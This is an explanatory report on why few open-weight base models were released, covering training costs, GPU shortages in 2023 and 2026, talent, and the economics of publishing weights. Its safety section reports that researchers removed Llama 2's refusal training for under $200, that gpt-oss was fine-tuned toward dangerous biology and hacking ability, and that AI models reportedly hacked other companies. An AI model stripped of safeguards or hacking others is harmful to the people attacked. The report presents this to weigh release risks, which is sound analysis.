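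Many readers missed that DeepSeek's figure covers only one training run. *Challenges and Applications of Large Language Models* (2025), for example, calls DeepSeek cost-efficient because its training cost $5 million to $6 million, compared with about $100 million for GPT-4o. OpenAI has not published GPT-4o's training cost, so the paper compares a figure based on DeepSeek's own count of GPU-hours with a rough outside figure.

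DeepSeek hasn't disclosed its experiments, so outsiders can't give the true total. If final runs took the same share of its compute as at the three companies Denain and Wu studied, the research behind the model would have cost between $25 million and $58 million in compute at the same hourly price. That is roughly 4.5 to 10 times the widely quoted figure, though still modest by American standards.

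Several developers of open base models have disclosed final training runs in the same low range, and the table shows what four of them would cost at $2 per GPU-hour. Larger models can cost far more. Meta reported about 30.8 million H100 GPU-hours for Llama 3.1 405B, which comes to more than $60 million at that rate. The chips in the table differ, and an H100 or H800 does about three times as much arithmetic per hour as an A100.

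| Model | Released | Chip | GPU-hours | Price at $2 per GPU-hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPT-7B | May 2023 | A100 | 0.10 million | $0.2 million |
| Llama 2 70B | July 2023 | A100 | 1.72 million | $3.4 million |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | H800 | 2.79 million | $5.6 million |
| Olmo 3 32B, before its versions split | 2025 | H100 | 1.12 million | $2.2 million |

### Frontier costs in 2026

The most expensive runs now cost far more than this. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* uses Epoch AI's database to chart the estimated cost, in 2023 dollars, of the most expensive training run to date. By July 2026 the record was hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times what it was in 2023, when GPT-4 held it. The estimates count only the hardware's loss of value and the energy used during the final run, as does the method Cottier and colleagues prefer.

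A tenfold increase in cost in a little over three years is fast, but the trend that Cottier and colleagues found, 2.4-fold a year, would have produced about an 18-fold increase. Forecasts of even faster growth have been less accurate. *Reducing the Barriers to Entry for Foundation Model Training* projected that a single model could cost $93 billion at cloud prices by 2028, which would require roughly fivefold growth every year from 2023.

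Spending by whole companies has grown much faster than the price of a final run. Epoch AI's breakdown of company budgets cites press reports that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on training models in 2025, out of total expenses of about $9.7 billion. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates Anthropic's spending on all compute at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, up from $433 million in all of 2023. OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to compute for 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget, according to Epoch AI. Much of this money pays for inference (answering users' requests), so none of these totals is the price of a model.

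The gap between the two kinds of figure helps explain why public statements about cost vary so much. In April 2024 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that models then in training cost close to $1 billion and that he expected runs of $5 billion to $10 billion in 2025 or 2026. Poleg's chart shows nothing near those amounts. Amodei may have counted more than a final run's share of the hardware, or he may have expected costs to grow faster than they did. Companies rarely publish how they reach such numbers, so outsiders can't tell which.

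### The falling price of a given ability

Training a model that matches an older one quickly gets cheaper, even though the cost of training the best model keeps rising.

GPT-3, from 2020, scored 43.9% on MMLU. *Reducing the Barriers to Entry for Foundation Model Training* estimates that training it would have cost about $4.8 million at cloud prices. Meta's LLaMA-13B, released in February 2023, scored 46.9%. Meta trained its 13 billion parameters on a trillion tokens, which took 7.8 × 10²² FLOP by the formula. At MosaicML's utilization and price, the run would have cost just under $400,000. That is about a twelfth of the GPT-3 estimate after less than three years, a fall of about 2.5-fold a year.

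Using less compute cut the cost about fourfold, because LLaMA-13B is a much smaller model, even though Meta trained it on more text. Better and cheaper chips cut the cost by the remaining factor of three. Cottier and colleagues assume that chips deliver about 38% more computation per dollar each year, which would account for most of that threefold drop.

The other comparison is between GPT-4, which scored 86.4% on MMLU in March 2023, and DeepSeek-V3, which scored 88.5% in December 2024. DeepSeek-V3's final run cost $5.6 million, against an amortized $40 million for GPT-4, or perhaps $80 million at rental prices. The cost fell three- to fivefold a year, depending on which GPT-4 figure you use.

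MMLU is a weak measure for this comparison. By late 2024 most good models scored in the high eighties, and a developer can raise a score by choosing training text that resembles the test. The comparison also counts only final training runs. A developer matching a model from two years earlier knows it can be done, and often knows how, while the first developer had to pay to find out. Part of the fall in price therefore comes from research that others already paid for.

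### Do cheap open models disprove the high costs?

Grogan (2026), in *The End of the Foundation Model Era*, calls the result of DeepSeek's R1 a "structural refutation" of the idea that high training costs protect the leading companies from competition. R1, a reasoning model built on DeepSeek-V3, matched or beat OpenAI's o1 at a reported cost of under $6 million, about a thousandth of the lower end of Amodei's forecast.

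The under-$6 million figure is about right for the final runs. The GPU-hours for DeepSeek-V3, plus the 147,000 that Lambert gives for R1's reinforcement learning, cost $5.9 million in total. But the figure is a poor comparison for Amodei's forecast, which was about the most capable models of a later year. R1 matched a model that OpenAI had already shown to the public, and a developer can sometimes match an existing model cheaply even if the original was expensive to train.

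The accounts of MiniMax and Z.ai are a better test, because both are Chinese companies that release capable open-weight models on much smaller budgets than OpenAI's. They spent $141 million and $216 million on research compute in about a year, which is far less than OpenAI's $5 billion but more than they should have needed if disciplined engineering alone made such models cost $6 million. A cheap open model therefore shows that a company doesn't need billions to build a good one, but not that anyone can do so for a few million dollars.

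Grogan argues that rising spending doesn't prove that large budgets are needed. Amazon, Google and Microsoft invest in AI companies that then spend the money on those same firms' cloud services, which in Grogan's view gives everyone involved a reason to use more compute than necessary. This is a fair warning, but it is less convincing for the two Chinese companies, which had far less money to waste yet also spent several times more on other research compute than on final runs.

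Grogan also notes that OpenAI used less pretraining compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, and concludes that frontier ability no longer requires massive pretraining. That may be true of pretraining alone, but developers have shifted some of their spending to reinforcement learning and experiments, which are also part of the cost of building a model.

The evidence better supports a narrower version of the argument, that a follower pays much less than a leader. Denain and Wu say this is because followers can read published research, hear rumours, study how a leading model behaves, or train on its outputs. Anthropic says MiniMax collected more than 13 million exchanges with Claude to use as training data. A follower should then need fewer experiments, so final runs should take a larger share of its compute. MiniMax fits that prediction, but Z.ai's share is close to OpenAI's. Denain and Wu consider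 three companies too few to settle the question.

The cost relevant to the 2023 shortage is that of following earlier work, since a developer could release a useful base model without inventing GPT-4. The developer still needed several million dollars for a final training run like Llama 2 70B's, and several times that for the experiments and staff behind it. A large company could easily afford this, but a university group or volunteer project usually couldn't unless someone donated the compute.

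### Paid once, in advance

Pretraining is an extreme example of a fixed cost, one that stays the same however many people use the product. Meta would have paid the same to pretrain Llama 2 70B whether nobody downloaded it or ten million people did. Each extra copy costs only the storage and bandwidth for a file. MPT-7B's weights take up about 13 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, so sending them to one more user costs about as much as sending a few films.

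The marginal cost, or the cost of serving one more user, is higher if the developer also runs the model, because every request uses chips and electricity. With a downloadable model, whoever runs it pays for those. Touvron, Martin and colleagues argued that releasing Llama 2 would save energy because other companies wouldn't have to repeat the pretraining.

A developer who rents chips also has to pay for the experiments and the final run months before the model earns anything. One who builds the computers needs far more money up front. Epoch AI puts the up-front cost of a typical one-gigawatt AI data centre at $38 billion, and the cost of operating it at $0.9 billion a year. The largest companies are now planning infrastructure that costs tens to hundreds of billions of dollars, which Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes as well beyond their current profits.

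Some of that money is recoverable, because chips and buildings keep much of their value after a training run, and their owner can rent them out or use them to train something else. The money spent on GPU-hours and salaries is a sunk cost, meaning the developer can't get it back. If the run fails, or a rival releases a better model in the same month, few people will want the resulting model.

The file also loses value quickly, because the cost of matching it keeps falling. At 2.5-fold a year, the slower of the two rates above, a base model that cost $4.3 million in July 2023 would have cost about $1.7 million to match a year later. Its developer has little time to earn the money back, and can do so only by charging users more than it costs to run the model. Once the weights are public and the license allows it, any company with enough chips can run the same model and charge less.

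## Why did the rush for AI chips yield so few open base models?

Companies that could afford a training run in 2023 still had to find the chips. Nearly all of them wanted Nvidia's H100, which did about 2.3 times as much training work per hour as the older A100. *Nvidia H100 GPUs* (Pascal, 2023) reports that, according to cloud executives, Microsoft and Google had effectively run out of capacity by August for new customers who wanted hundreds or thousands of H100s, and Amazon was close to it. Despite all the money going into chips, by the end of the year outsiders could download only about six base models that came near GPT-3.5.

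### The H100 market in 2023

Nvidia declined to comment on how many H100s it was shipping, so most figures for 2023 are estimates. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia to Sell 550,000 H100 GPUs for AI in 2023* (2023) is based on what insiders told the Financial Times. Pascal drew on conversations with cloud executives, founders and engineers. Cheah wrote *$2 H100s*, a look back at the boom, in October 2024.

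| Measure | Figure | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| H100s shipped in 2023 | about 550,000, most of them to American technology companies | Estimate by unnamed insiders, in Tom's Hardware |
| Price of one card | about $30,000 | US retail price, in Tom's Hardware |
| Price of a server with eight H100s | $300,000 to $380,000 | Market range, in Pascal |
| H100s that buyers wanted | about 432,000 | Pascal's own guess |
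| Wait for an order of 5,000 | four to six months | Pascal's estimate |
| Rent for one H100 | $4.70 an hour at first, later above $8 | Cheah, looking back |

The figure of 432,000 is the weakest. Pascal added up round numbers, such as 50,000 for OpenAI, 30,000 for each of four big cloud companies and 100,000 for the smaller clouds together. The total assumes that Meta wanted 100,000 chips, as Pascal had heard. With Pascal's lower figure for Meta, 25,000, it falls to 357,000. It also counts some chips twice, once for the cloud company and once for the customer renting from it, and leaves out Chinese companies. Pascal warned that the guesses could be "wildly overstated". Some buyers also ordered chips they didn't yet need because they feared finding none later, which made the shortage worse.

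Nvidia couldn't quickly make more AI chips because of a late step in production. Patel, Xie and Wong reported in *AI Capacity Constraints* (July 2023) that the processors themselves were easy to get. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes them, was using less than 70% of the relevant production capacity because sales of phones and PCs had slumped. But an H100 also needs several stacks of very fast memory, mounted beside the processor on a thin layer of silicon that connects them. TSMC calls this assembly method CoWoS, short for "chip on wafer on substrate". Most of the demand for it came from AI, so the slump in phones freed up little CoWoS capacity. The memory was also scarce, and the South Korean company SK Hynix made more than 95% of the newest type.

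Patel and colleagues expected Nvidia to have no spare H100s until early 2024 and to raise production to more than 400,000 a quarter. At that rate, about three months of production would cover everything on Pascal's list.

### Nvidia chose its customers

Pascal reports that Nvidia responded to the shortage partly by raising prices, but mainly by giving each customer an allocation. It wanted to know who would end up using the chips. A cloud company could get extra H100s by bringing in a customer Nvidia liked, typically a famous brand or a startup whose founders had strong reputations. Buyers who placed bigger orders and paid more in advance also got more.

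Pascal also thought that Nvidia favoured cloud companies that weren't designing rival chips, but called this speculation. Estimates of H100 numbers are consistent with this. CoreWeave, a young cloud company in which Nvidia had invested, had bookings for 35,000 to 40,000, though many of these chips weren't yet running, while Google, which makes its own AI chips, had about 25,000.

Whether a developer planned to publish its weights doesn't seem to have affected its access to chips. A university lab or volunteer project would have done badly on reputation, order size and advance payment.

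Renting was hard for small groups too. Cheah recalls that cloud companies pushed customers to commit for three to five years at $4 or more per GPU-hour, usually with at least half the money up front. Meta's final training run for Llama 2 70B took 1.72 million GPU-hours on A100s, equivalent to about 750,000 on H100s, which would cost $3 million at $4 an hour. A cluster of 512 H100s could have finished that run in two months. But a developer who wanted only one such model would have paid about $54 million for a three-year contract on that cluster, mostly for time they didn't need. Pascal says startups were signing contracts of similar size, $10 million to $50 million over three years.

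The chip shortage kept some people out by raising the price of getting started far above the price of a training run. It did the most harm to the groups that had published their models in 2022.

### How few chips a base model needs

Total demand for chips is still a poor guide to how many base models will appear, because each model needs few of them. Suppose a hundred developers had each trained a model like Llama 2 70B in 2023, and each had used as much compute on experiments, relative to the final run, as Ai2 did for Olmo 3. Together they would have used less than a tenth of the compute that 550,000 H100s can provide in a year. Real clusters were small compared with Nvidia's output. Pascal lists 384 A100s for Falcon-40B and 3,500 H100s for the model from Inflection, an American startup, that matched GPT-3.5.

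For pretraining, though, those chips have to be housed together. Each chip works on its own share of the text, then all of them combine their corrections to the weights before the next step. A run repeats this many thousands of times, so slow connections leave expensive chips idle. One cloud executive told Pascal that every customer who trained across several servers asked for InfiniBand, a very fast kind of networking. Inference often fits on a single server. Cheah puts most fine-tuning at four servers or fewer, and pretraining at sixteen or more, even for a model with 7 billion parameters. A cloud company could therefore have hundreds of H100s for rent but no connected cluster large enough for a pretraining run.

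Much of the demand for AI chips came from inference, which means running existing models such as those behind ChatGPT. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company was so short of chips that it would prefer people to use its products less. If forced to choose, he would have taken more capacity for inference over more for training.

Inference and fine-tuning don't account for all the demand for chips, because developers were also pretraining far more models than they made public. Pascal found that some customers renting hundreds or thousands of H100s from the smaller clouds were fine-tuning existing models, but most were new startups building models from scratch. Patel and colleagues knew of more than a dozen businesses that were trying to train a language model on their own data.

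### Models that stayed private

Pascal's list of likely buyers includes seven AI companies. Only two of them, Meta and Mistral, released the weights of a strong base model in 2023. The others included OpenAI, Anthropic and Character.AI, which sold access to their models or built products on them.

Inflection, one of the largest buyers, had ordered 22,000 H100s, more than six times the number it had used to train a model that matched GPT-3.5. It used its models for Pi, a chatbot for personal conversation, and never published their weights.

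Bloomberg, the financial data company, announced BloombergGPT, a model with 50 billion parameters, in March 2023. About half of its training text came from financial documents that Bloomberg had collected over decades. Training took about 1.3 million GPU-hours on A100s, three-quarters of what Meta used for Llama 2 70B. Bloomberg described the work in detail but did not release the weights, partly because people can sometimes extract passages of the training text from a model.

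Companies that train on their own records often want their own model because they have private data, and that data also gives most of them a good reason not to release the model. The dozen or more businesses that Patel and colleagues had heard about were therefore unlikely to add much to the supply of open models, however many chips they got.

### A free model removes the reason to train another

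Cheah argues that good open models reduced the demand for chips. In 2023, many startups and large companies planned to build small and medium-sized specialised models, and they reserved H100s for years ahead. Meta and others then released models such as Llama 3 for free. Most of the companies that had reserved chips found that fine-tuning a free model gave better results for much less money. They stopped training from scratch but still had to pay for their contracts, so they resold the unused hours. By August 2024, anyone willing to bid for short slots could rent an H100 for $1 to $2 an hour. By Cheah's calculation, renting out a new H100 for less than $1.65 an hour would lose money over five years.

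Cheah estimated that fewer than 20 teams in the world were still pretraining models with 70 billion parameters or more, and fewer than 30 were pretraining smaller ones. More than 50 H100 clusters were large enough for the work, so there were more clusters than teams to fill them. These counts are Cheah's own, and Cheah co-founded Featherless.AI, which sells access to open models and so gains when customers give up on training models themselves.

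Open models were only one cause of the fall in rents. Cheah also attributes it to the largest developers leaving the rental market to build their own clusters, the long-awaited arrival of chips ordered in 2023, and cheaper chips proving good enough for inference. None of the evidence separates the effect of Llama 3 from that of these other causes.

The argument can't explain early 2023, when the only good free base model was LLaMA and its license ruled out commercial use. It works better from July, when Llama 2 came out and a company thinking of spending millions on a 70-billion-parameter model had to expect to beat one it could download for free. If Cheah is right, each good open release discourages others from training something similar, so a market with good open models will have few of them. A short list of base models may then mean that people who want one are well supplied.

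### Were people scarcer than chips?

In a November 2026 podcast, an interviewer asked Dylan Patel, who runs the research firm SemiAnalysis and co-wrote the 2023 report on chip supply, why nobody in the United States had simply spent a few billion dollars on an open model to beat the Chinese models Kimi and DeepSeek. Lambert (2026), who agrees with Patel, quotes his answer in *Open-source AI without Jensen*: "It's not money, it's talent, man." Patel said that most of the best researchers work at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, and that the rest are spread across a hundred startups.

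The open models of 2022 and 2023 strongly support this view. BLOOM's developers used slightly more GPU-hours than Meta used for LLaMA-65B and got a much weaker model, because Meta's team knew how to use the compute well. A researcher quoted by Pascal blames the poor results of both OPT and BLOOM mostly on a number format. Chips can store 16-bit numbers in an older format that keeps more digits or in a newer one, bfloat16, that keeps fewer digits but covers a much wider range, so very large and very small values don't break the training. OPT used the older format. BLOOM's developers used bfloat16 for the final run but had done most of their early tests in the older format, and the results didn't carry over. This explanation overstates the format's role, since both models were also trained on little text for their size, but a more experienced team would have been less likely to make either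 mistake.

Falcon-180B is the clearest example of a large budget that didn't produce a proportionately better model. The Technology Innovation Institute, which Abu Dhabi's government funds, trained it with about 4.5 times the compute used for Llama 2 70B. Falcon-180B scored 68.7 on Hugging Face's leaderboard, which then averaged four tests, while Llama 2 70B scored 67.4.

Mistral had far less money and did much better for its size. Its three founders started the company in spring 2023, raised about €105 million, and released Mistral 7B that September. Arthur Mensch had co-written DeepMind's Chinchilla paper, and Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix had worked on LLaMA at Meta. The Mistral 7B paper thanks CoreWeave for help with the company's cluster, and also the operators of Leonardo, a public supercomputer in Italy. The founders' experience helped them get chips at the height of the shortage,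 when many better-funded companies were still waiting. This fits Pascal's account, in which a startup's reputation helped it get chips.

DeepSeek is a partial exception. It had plenty of chips because High-Flyer, the hedge fund behind it, had built a cluster of about 10,000 A100s before American export controls stopped their sale to China in 2022. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, described the staff as mostly recent graduates and doctoral students from leading Chinese universities. So the people who can build a strong base model don't all come from a few famous labs, and an organisation can train its own if it has the chips for them to practise on.

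Patel's examples also weaken the argument. Patel names DeepMind and Meta among the employers of the best researchers, but also lists them, along with xAI, the maker of Grok, as companies that have regularly fallen behind Chinese labs while spending more. If so, gathering talented people doesn't guarantee success either. Patel also rates the staff of Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of Kimi, as probably about as skilled as those at the American labs, and says a shortage of compute holds them back. Lambert's conclusion is less absolute than Patel's slogan. Lambert concludes that billions of dollars and solid people may still not be enough, and that a successful lab "normally" needs something special as well.

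Access to chips also affects who a lab can hire and keep, because researchers go where they can run experiments. Inflection had both money and chips, yet in March 2024 Microsoft hired most of its staff, including its co-founder Mustafa Suleyman. In 2024 Google spent $2.7 billion on a deal that brought back Noam Shazeer, one of the inventors of the design behind today's language models. The Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn reports in *硅谷AI现状* ("The state of AI in Silicon Valley") that Shazeer later left for OpenAI after Google reassigned some of his team's compute.

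The shortage of skilled people explains well why so few outsiders could train a good base model in 2023, but not why the labs with the best people released so few weights. DeepMind had the staff and chips to make Chinchilla almost a year before LLaMA, but kept the weights private.

### Training data

Training text was much scarcer in 2022, when OPT's developers ran short of it, than in 2023. In April 2023 the startup Together released RedPajama, an open copy of LLaMA's training mixture with about 1.2 trillion tokens, enough for a 60-billion-parameter model at the usual 20 tokens per parameter. In June the Falcon team published 600 billion tokens of filtered web text.

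Quality remained harder to achieve. 01.AI credited the performance of its Yi-34B model mainly to filtering and removing duplicates from 3.1 trillion tokens. This work depends on skilled people running many small experiments, so quality was partly a talent problem too.

Legal risk gave developers a reason not to disclose their training data. Meta's LLaMA paper listed the model's data sources, including a collection of pirated books. Book authors sued Meta in July 2023. The Llama 2 paper, published the same month, described its training data only as coming from publicly available sources. This made it harder for others to reproduce the model, though anyone could still download it.

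### The squeeze of 2026

Chips are scarce again. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) found that the price of renting an H100 for a year rose almost 40% between October 2025 and March 2026. By then, customers had booked all the new capacity due to open before August or September. When the firm tried to rent just 64 H100s or H200s, half the providers it asked had none left. SemiAnalysis arranges such rentals itself, so it isn't neutral, but other sources support its findings. Jeong's Korean news article *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져* (2026) reports a September rent of $3.28 an hour on the trading platform Ornn, up from $2.69 a month earlier.

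| Date | Rent per H100-hour | Kind of rental | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $4.70 to more than $8 | Mostly long contracts | Cheah |
| Early 2024 | $2.85 | Typical price across several providers | Cheah |
| August 2024 | $1 to $2 | Auctions of days or weeks | Cheah |
| October 2025 | $1.70 | One-year contract | SemiAnalysis |
| March 2026 | $2.35 | One-year contract | SemiAnalysis |
| September 2026 | $3.28 | Hourly cloud rate | Jeong |

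Short rentals usually cost more than long ones, so the rows aren't strictly comparable, but the direction is clear. In November, Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, said that customers were renewing long leases on chips of the H100's generation at up to twice the original price, according to Eastmoney's *直击英伟达财报电话会* (2026), a Chinese report of the company's earnings call. Chips that old ordinarily lose value.

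This shortage has come despite an enormous rise in supply. Nvidia took in $107.6 billion from data centres in its latest quarter, 25 times the $4.28 billion it earned between February and April 2023. Demand has grown even faster, and most of the growth is in inference. SemiAnalysis attributes it to AI agents, which call a model many times during a long task, to tools that generate images and video, and to open models such as GLM and Kimi K2.5. Cheah blamed free weights for the fall in rents in 2024, but they are now helping to push rents up. A good open model reduces the number of people who train their own models and increases the number who need chips for inference, and in 2026 the second effect is larger.

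The biggest buyers are the leading closed labs. Hindustan Times' *The desperate hunt for AI computing power is upending Silicon Valley* (2026) describes bitter rivals forming alliances to get compute. Wallstreetcn reports that in one such deal in May, SpaceX agreed to supply Anthropic with more than 300 megawatts of capacity, including 220,000 Nvidia chips. That is about half the number Pascal guessed the whole market wanted in 2023.

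Smaller companies now face terms much like those of 2023. Some cloud companies ask startups for multiyear contracts, up to 30% of the money in advance and a guarantor, according to Wallstreetcn. The Information's *AI Inference Startups Are Quietly Buying Their Own Chips* reports that some startups that run models for other companies on rented chips have started buying hardware because they can't get enough capacity to serve their customers.

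Rents haven't fallen yet, but there are small signs of the over-ordering that came before the last time they fell. In The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don't Need*, brokers said that some AI startups were quietly trying to pass on servers they had rented.

The supply of base models has not tracked the supply of chips. Chip rents fell through 2024 while, by Cheah's count, the number of teams pretraining models shrank. Rents have risen sharply in 2026, yet Chinese developers and the American startup Thinking Machines have kept publishing strong open-weight models. A lack of chips can keep particular groups from training models, as it did in 2023, but the decision to publish depends on other things.

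The 2026 chip shortage matters more after a model is released. Lambert notes that inference startups are struggling to get chips because Anthropic and OpenAI are buying so much capacity, so the startups have little reason to undercut one another. A company that can't run an open model on its own chips may pay a large markup to whoever runs it, even though the weights are free.

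## What does a developer gain or lose by releasing the weights?

A developer that keeps its model closed can earn back its fixed costs by charging more for each request than the request costs to run. If it had spent $16.7 million, the cost of Ai2's compute for Olmo 3, and earned $1 above running costs on every million tokens, it would need to serve 16.7 trillion tokens to break even, before paying any salaries. A rival that could download the weights would not have to recover that cost, and could make money immediately by charging ten cents per million tokens above running costs.

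According to Fortune (2025), most leading labs keep their models private because rivals can copy or fine-tune a released model, or turn it into a commodity that buyers choose on price alone. The developer can still sell access to its own open model and use the license to make large hosts share their revenue, but it no longer sets the price by itself.

Nobody can withdraw weights once they are published, but a developer that sells access first can still publish them later. Waiting is therefore useful when nobody yet knows how well the model will sell or how people might misuse it.

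### The safety argument and its reply

When OpenAI launched GPT-4 in March 2023, its technical report left out the model's size, hardware, training data and training method, citing competition and safety. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told The Verge that week that competition was the more important reason at the time, and that safety would matter more as models became more capable. He also said OpenAI had been wrong to share its research so openly in earlier years.

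The safety argument for keeping weights closed is that the owner can still watch for dangerous requests, ban accounts and fix a weakness for every user at once after launch. The publisher of an open-weight model can do none of this for copies on other people's machines. It also can't rely on the refusals it trained into the model. Gade, Lermen and colleagues (2023), in *BadLlama*, removed the safety training from a 13-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2 for less than $200, and the model kept its general abilities.

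A base model hasn't had that safety training, which gives a cautious developer an extra reason to publish only a post-trained version, and some do. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) says the company gave the model additional safety training because it was releasing the weights. Anyone who wants to build something very different from it has to start with a model that Meta has already post-trained.

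In the best-known reply, *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues accept that nobody can recall or monitor open weights. They argue that the relevant quantity is marginal risk, the harm a release adds to what people could already do with closed models, search engines and other tools. Measuring it means naming a specific threat, assessing how serious it already is and how good the existing defences are, looking for evidence that open models make it worse, and asking how hard the new harm would be to defend against. They checked studies of misuse, including cyberattacks, biological weapons and phishing, against these steps and found that most had skipped some, so the research didn't establish how large the marginal risk was. This gap in the evidence for danger doesn't mean that release is safe.

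Before OpenAI released its gpt-oss models in August 2025, its researchers ran a similar test, fine-tuning the larger model to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and hacking. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, found that the fine-tuned model was still weaker than OpenAI's closed o3 model, though perhaps slightly more capable in biology than other open models.

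But every release raises the baseline against which the next model's marginal risk is measured. Ten developers could each show that their model adds almost no risk beyond the previous one, yet together they could still make a dangerous ability available to everyone. The marginal-risk argument is strongest for a developer that is behind. Muse Spark Open is weaker than Chinese models that anyone could already download, so Meta could release it without adding much to what a criminal could get, however dangerous open models are as a whole.

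Open access also helps defenders. In *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk*, Chan and Ortutay (2026) quote Matt Lane of the digital rights group Fight for the Future, who argues that people protecting voting and benefits systems from AI-assisted hacking need shared access to AI too. They also quote Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, who wants governments to pause all advanced AI development and points out that AI models, including one of Meta's, had recently hacked other companies. That hacking didn't depend on open weights, so it is a better argument against building such models than against publishing them.

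### How distillation weakens the case for closing

Even if a developer keeps its weights private, others can copy some of the model's abilities. Anyone with a paid account can distill the model by training another on its outputs, as Stanford's group did to make Alpaca. The copier pays the ordinary price per request and gets some of the benefit of the owner's post-training, which may have taken years of experiments.

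Keeping the weights closed still makes distillation harder. Someone who has the weights can record the probability the model gives to every possible next token, which teaches a student model more than the finished text does. The owner of a closed model usually shows only the text, and may also hide the model's reasoning, as OpenAI did with o1 in 2024, partly for competitive reasons. The owner can also forbid distillation in its terms and ban accounts that seem to be collecting data. If someone distills the model anyway, the result usually trails the original.

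Leading developers are trying to restrict distillation. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek and MiniMax of it, and Chan and Ortutay report that the Trump administration has vowed to crack down on Chinese companies that distill American models. In August 2026, Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, took the other side and defended the principle "that you can learn from anything you can observe", which would suit a company trying to catch up.

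Distillation shortens the time during which a closed model can earn a premium. Even if followers can come close within months, a developer that keeps its weights closed may still make most of the model's potential sales in that time, because newer models soon replace it. Distillation therefore weakens the case for keeping the weights closed but doesn't eliminate it.

Developers use distillation on their own models too. Nolan (2026) reports in *Meta launches new open-weight AI models* that Meta trained Muse Glimmer, an open model with 30 billion parameters, on the outputs of the larger Muse Spark, which was closed at the time. Releasing the smaller model gives outsiders something useful that fits on a good personal computer, while the developer keeps the more valuable model.

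### What a release can earn

Companies that make their money from other products have the clearest reason to give a model away. Two products are complements if one sells better when the other gets cheaper, like printers and ink, so a company that sells one gains if the other is free. Nvidia's chips and Amazon's cloud services are complements of AI models. Meta's case is a little different. It sells advertising in its apps and uses models to improve those apps, so it wants good models to be cheap and doesn't want to depend on a rival for them.

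Zuckerberg set out this reasoning in a public letter in July 2024, *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*. Apple's control of the iPhone had limited what Meta could build, and he didn't want a closed AI company to gain the same power over Meta. If many companies used Llama, they would write tools for it and make it cheaper to run. Meta had already saved billions of dollars this way by publishing its server and data centre designs, which suppliers adopted as a standard.

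Companies without Meta's advertising can also hope that their model becomes the standard. In autumn 2023, Lambert described how this worked for Llama 2 in the Interconnects post *Open, general-purpose LLM companies might not be viable*. Developers tried the model, then told their managers to use it in experimental products, and the managers pressed their cloud providers to offer it. Google and Amazon did, and Lambert guessed that they were probably sharing revenue with Meta in return. But very few models can be the standard at once. Lambert thought the best general model would be, and perhaps the best one for writing code, while far more companies than that were releasing models.

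A developer that releases its weights can benefit from other people's improvements, but the benefit is easy to overrate. After the LLaMA leak, Georgi Gerganov wrote llama.cpp, a program that runs language models on ordinary computers. Three years later, Muse Spark Open runs on it, and Meta didn't have to pay for that work. Fine-tuned versions are less useful to the original developer, because the changes to the weights don't carry over to its next base model. The developer mostly learns from them what its users want.

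Lambert also thought that open developers were missing the largest possible gain, which would come from sharing their data and methods. A small company had at most a twentieth of the research staff of OpenAI, Google or Meta, but all the small companies could together match a large lab if they shared. Instead they published weights, kept their data secret and repeated one another's work.

Releasing the weights also helps with hiring. Researchers like to work where others can see and use what they make, and a good open model shows their skill publicly. In the same post, Lambert called the models of 2023 mainly "recruiting and PR tools", because a better one would arrive within about three months, before anyone could earn much from them.

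A developer that is behind also gives up less by releasing its weights. If a rival has already released the weights of an equally good model, customers can get that quality for little more than the cost of running it, so the developer could hardly charge a premium for a closed version. The company with the best model has the most to lose. On this reasoning, leaders will keep their weights closed, followers will release theirs, and a company may switch as its position changes.

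### A two-period model of the choice

In *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025, revised November 2026), Xu, Wang and colleagues analyze part of this problem mathematically with a theory of three companies. An incumbent sells the only AI model available in the first period. A deployer adapts that model into an app, as the coding tool Cursor does with models from several developers. In the second period, an entrant offers a competing model of the same basic quality, and the deployer chooses again.

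In the first period the incumbent sets a fee *w* for each unit of use, which can be high or low, and a level of openness η, from zero up to some maximum. Openness covers everything that makes a model easier to adapt, such as downloadable weights, documentation, tools and license terms. The deployer then decides how much effort *Q* to put into the app. More effort makes a better app, and people use a better app more, so *Q* also stands for the amount of use. The deployer earns θ per unit of use and pays the fee, and its adaptation costs *cQ*²/(1 + η), where *c* sets how expensive the work is. Its profit is largest when

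*Q* = (1 + η)(θ − *w*) / 2*c*

A lower fee and greater openness both increase use. The incumbent collects *w* × *Q*.

In the second period the deployer can stay with the incumbent or switch to the entrant. It has learned how the incumbent's model behaves, which divides the cost of staying by 1 + *kQ*, where *k* is the strength of this learning. It can also reuse tools and settings the incumbent published to adapt the entrant's model, which divides the cost of switching by 1 + η. Both sellers now charge the low fee and open fully, because there is no third period. The deployer therefore stays if *kQ* is at least η. Openness increases use and therefore learning, but it also makes switching cheaper.

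Xu and colleagues find that the incumbent has only three strategies worth considering.

- **Harvest:** open fully, charge the high fee and accept that the deployer will leave.
- **Defend:** charge the high fee, but open only as far as the deployer will still stay.
- **Dominate:** charge the low fee, so that the deployer uses the model heavily and learns a lot about it. The incumbent can then open further without losing the customer.

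An example with invented numbers shows how the best choice changes. The deployer earns 5 per unit of use, *c* = 1, the high fee is 2.5, the low fee is 0.5 and the maximum openness is 1.5. Xu and colleagues use these values for some of their charts. The table gives the incumbent's total revenue over both periods.

| Strength of learning (*k*) | Harvest | Defend | Dominate | Openness under the best strategy |
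|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | **7.8** | 6.8 | 5.1 | 1.5 (full) |
| 0.20 | 7.8 | **7.9** | 7.2 | 0.33 |
| 0.25 | 7.8 | 8.6 | **9.0** | 1.29 |

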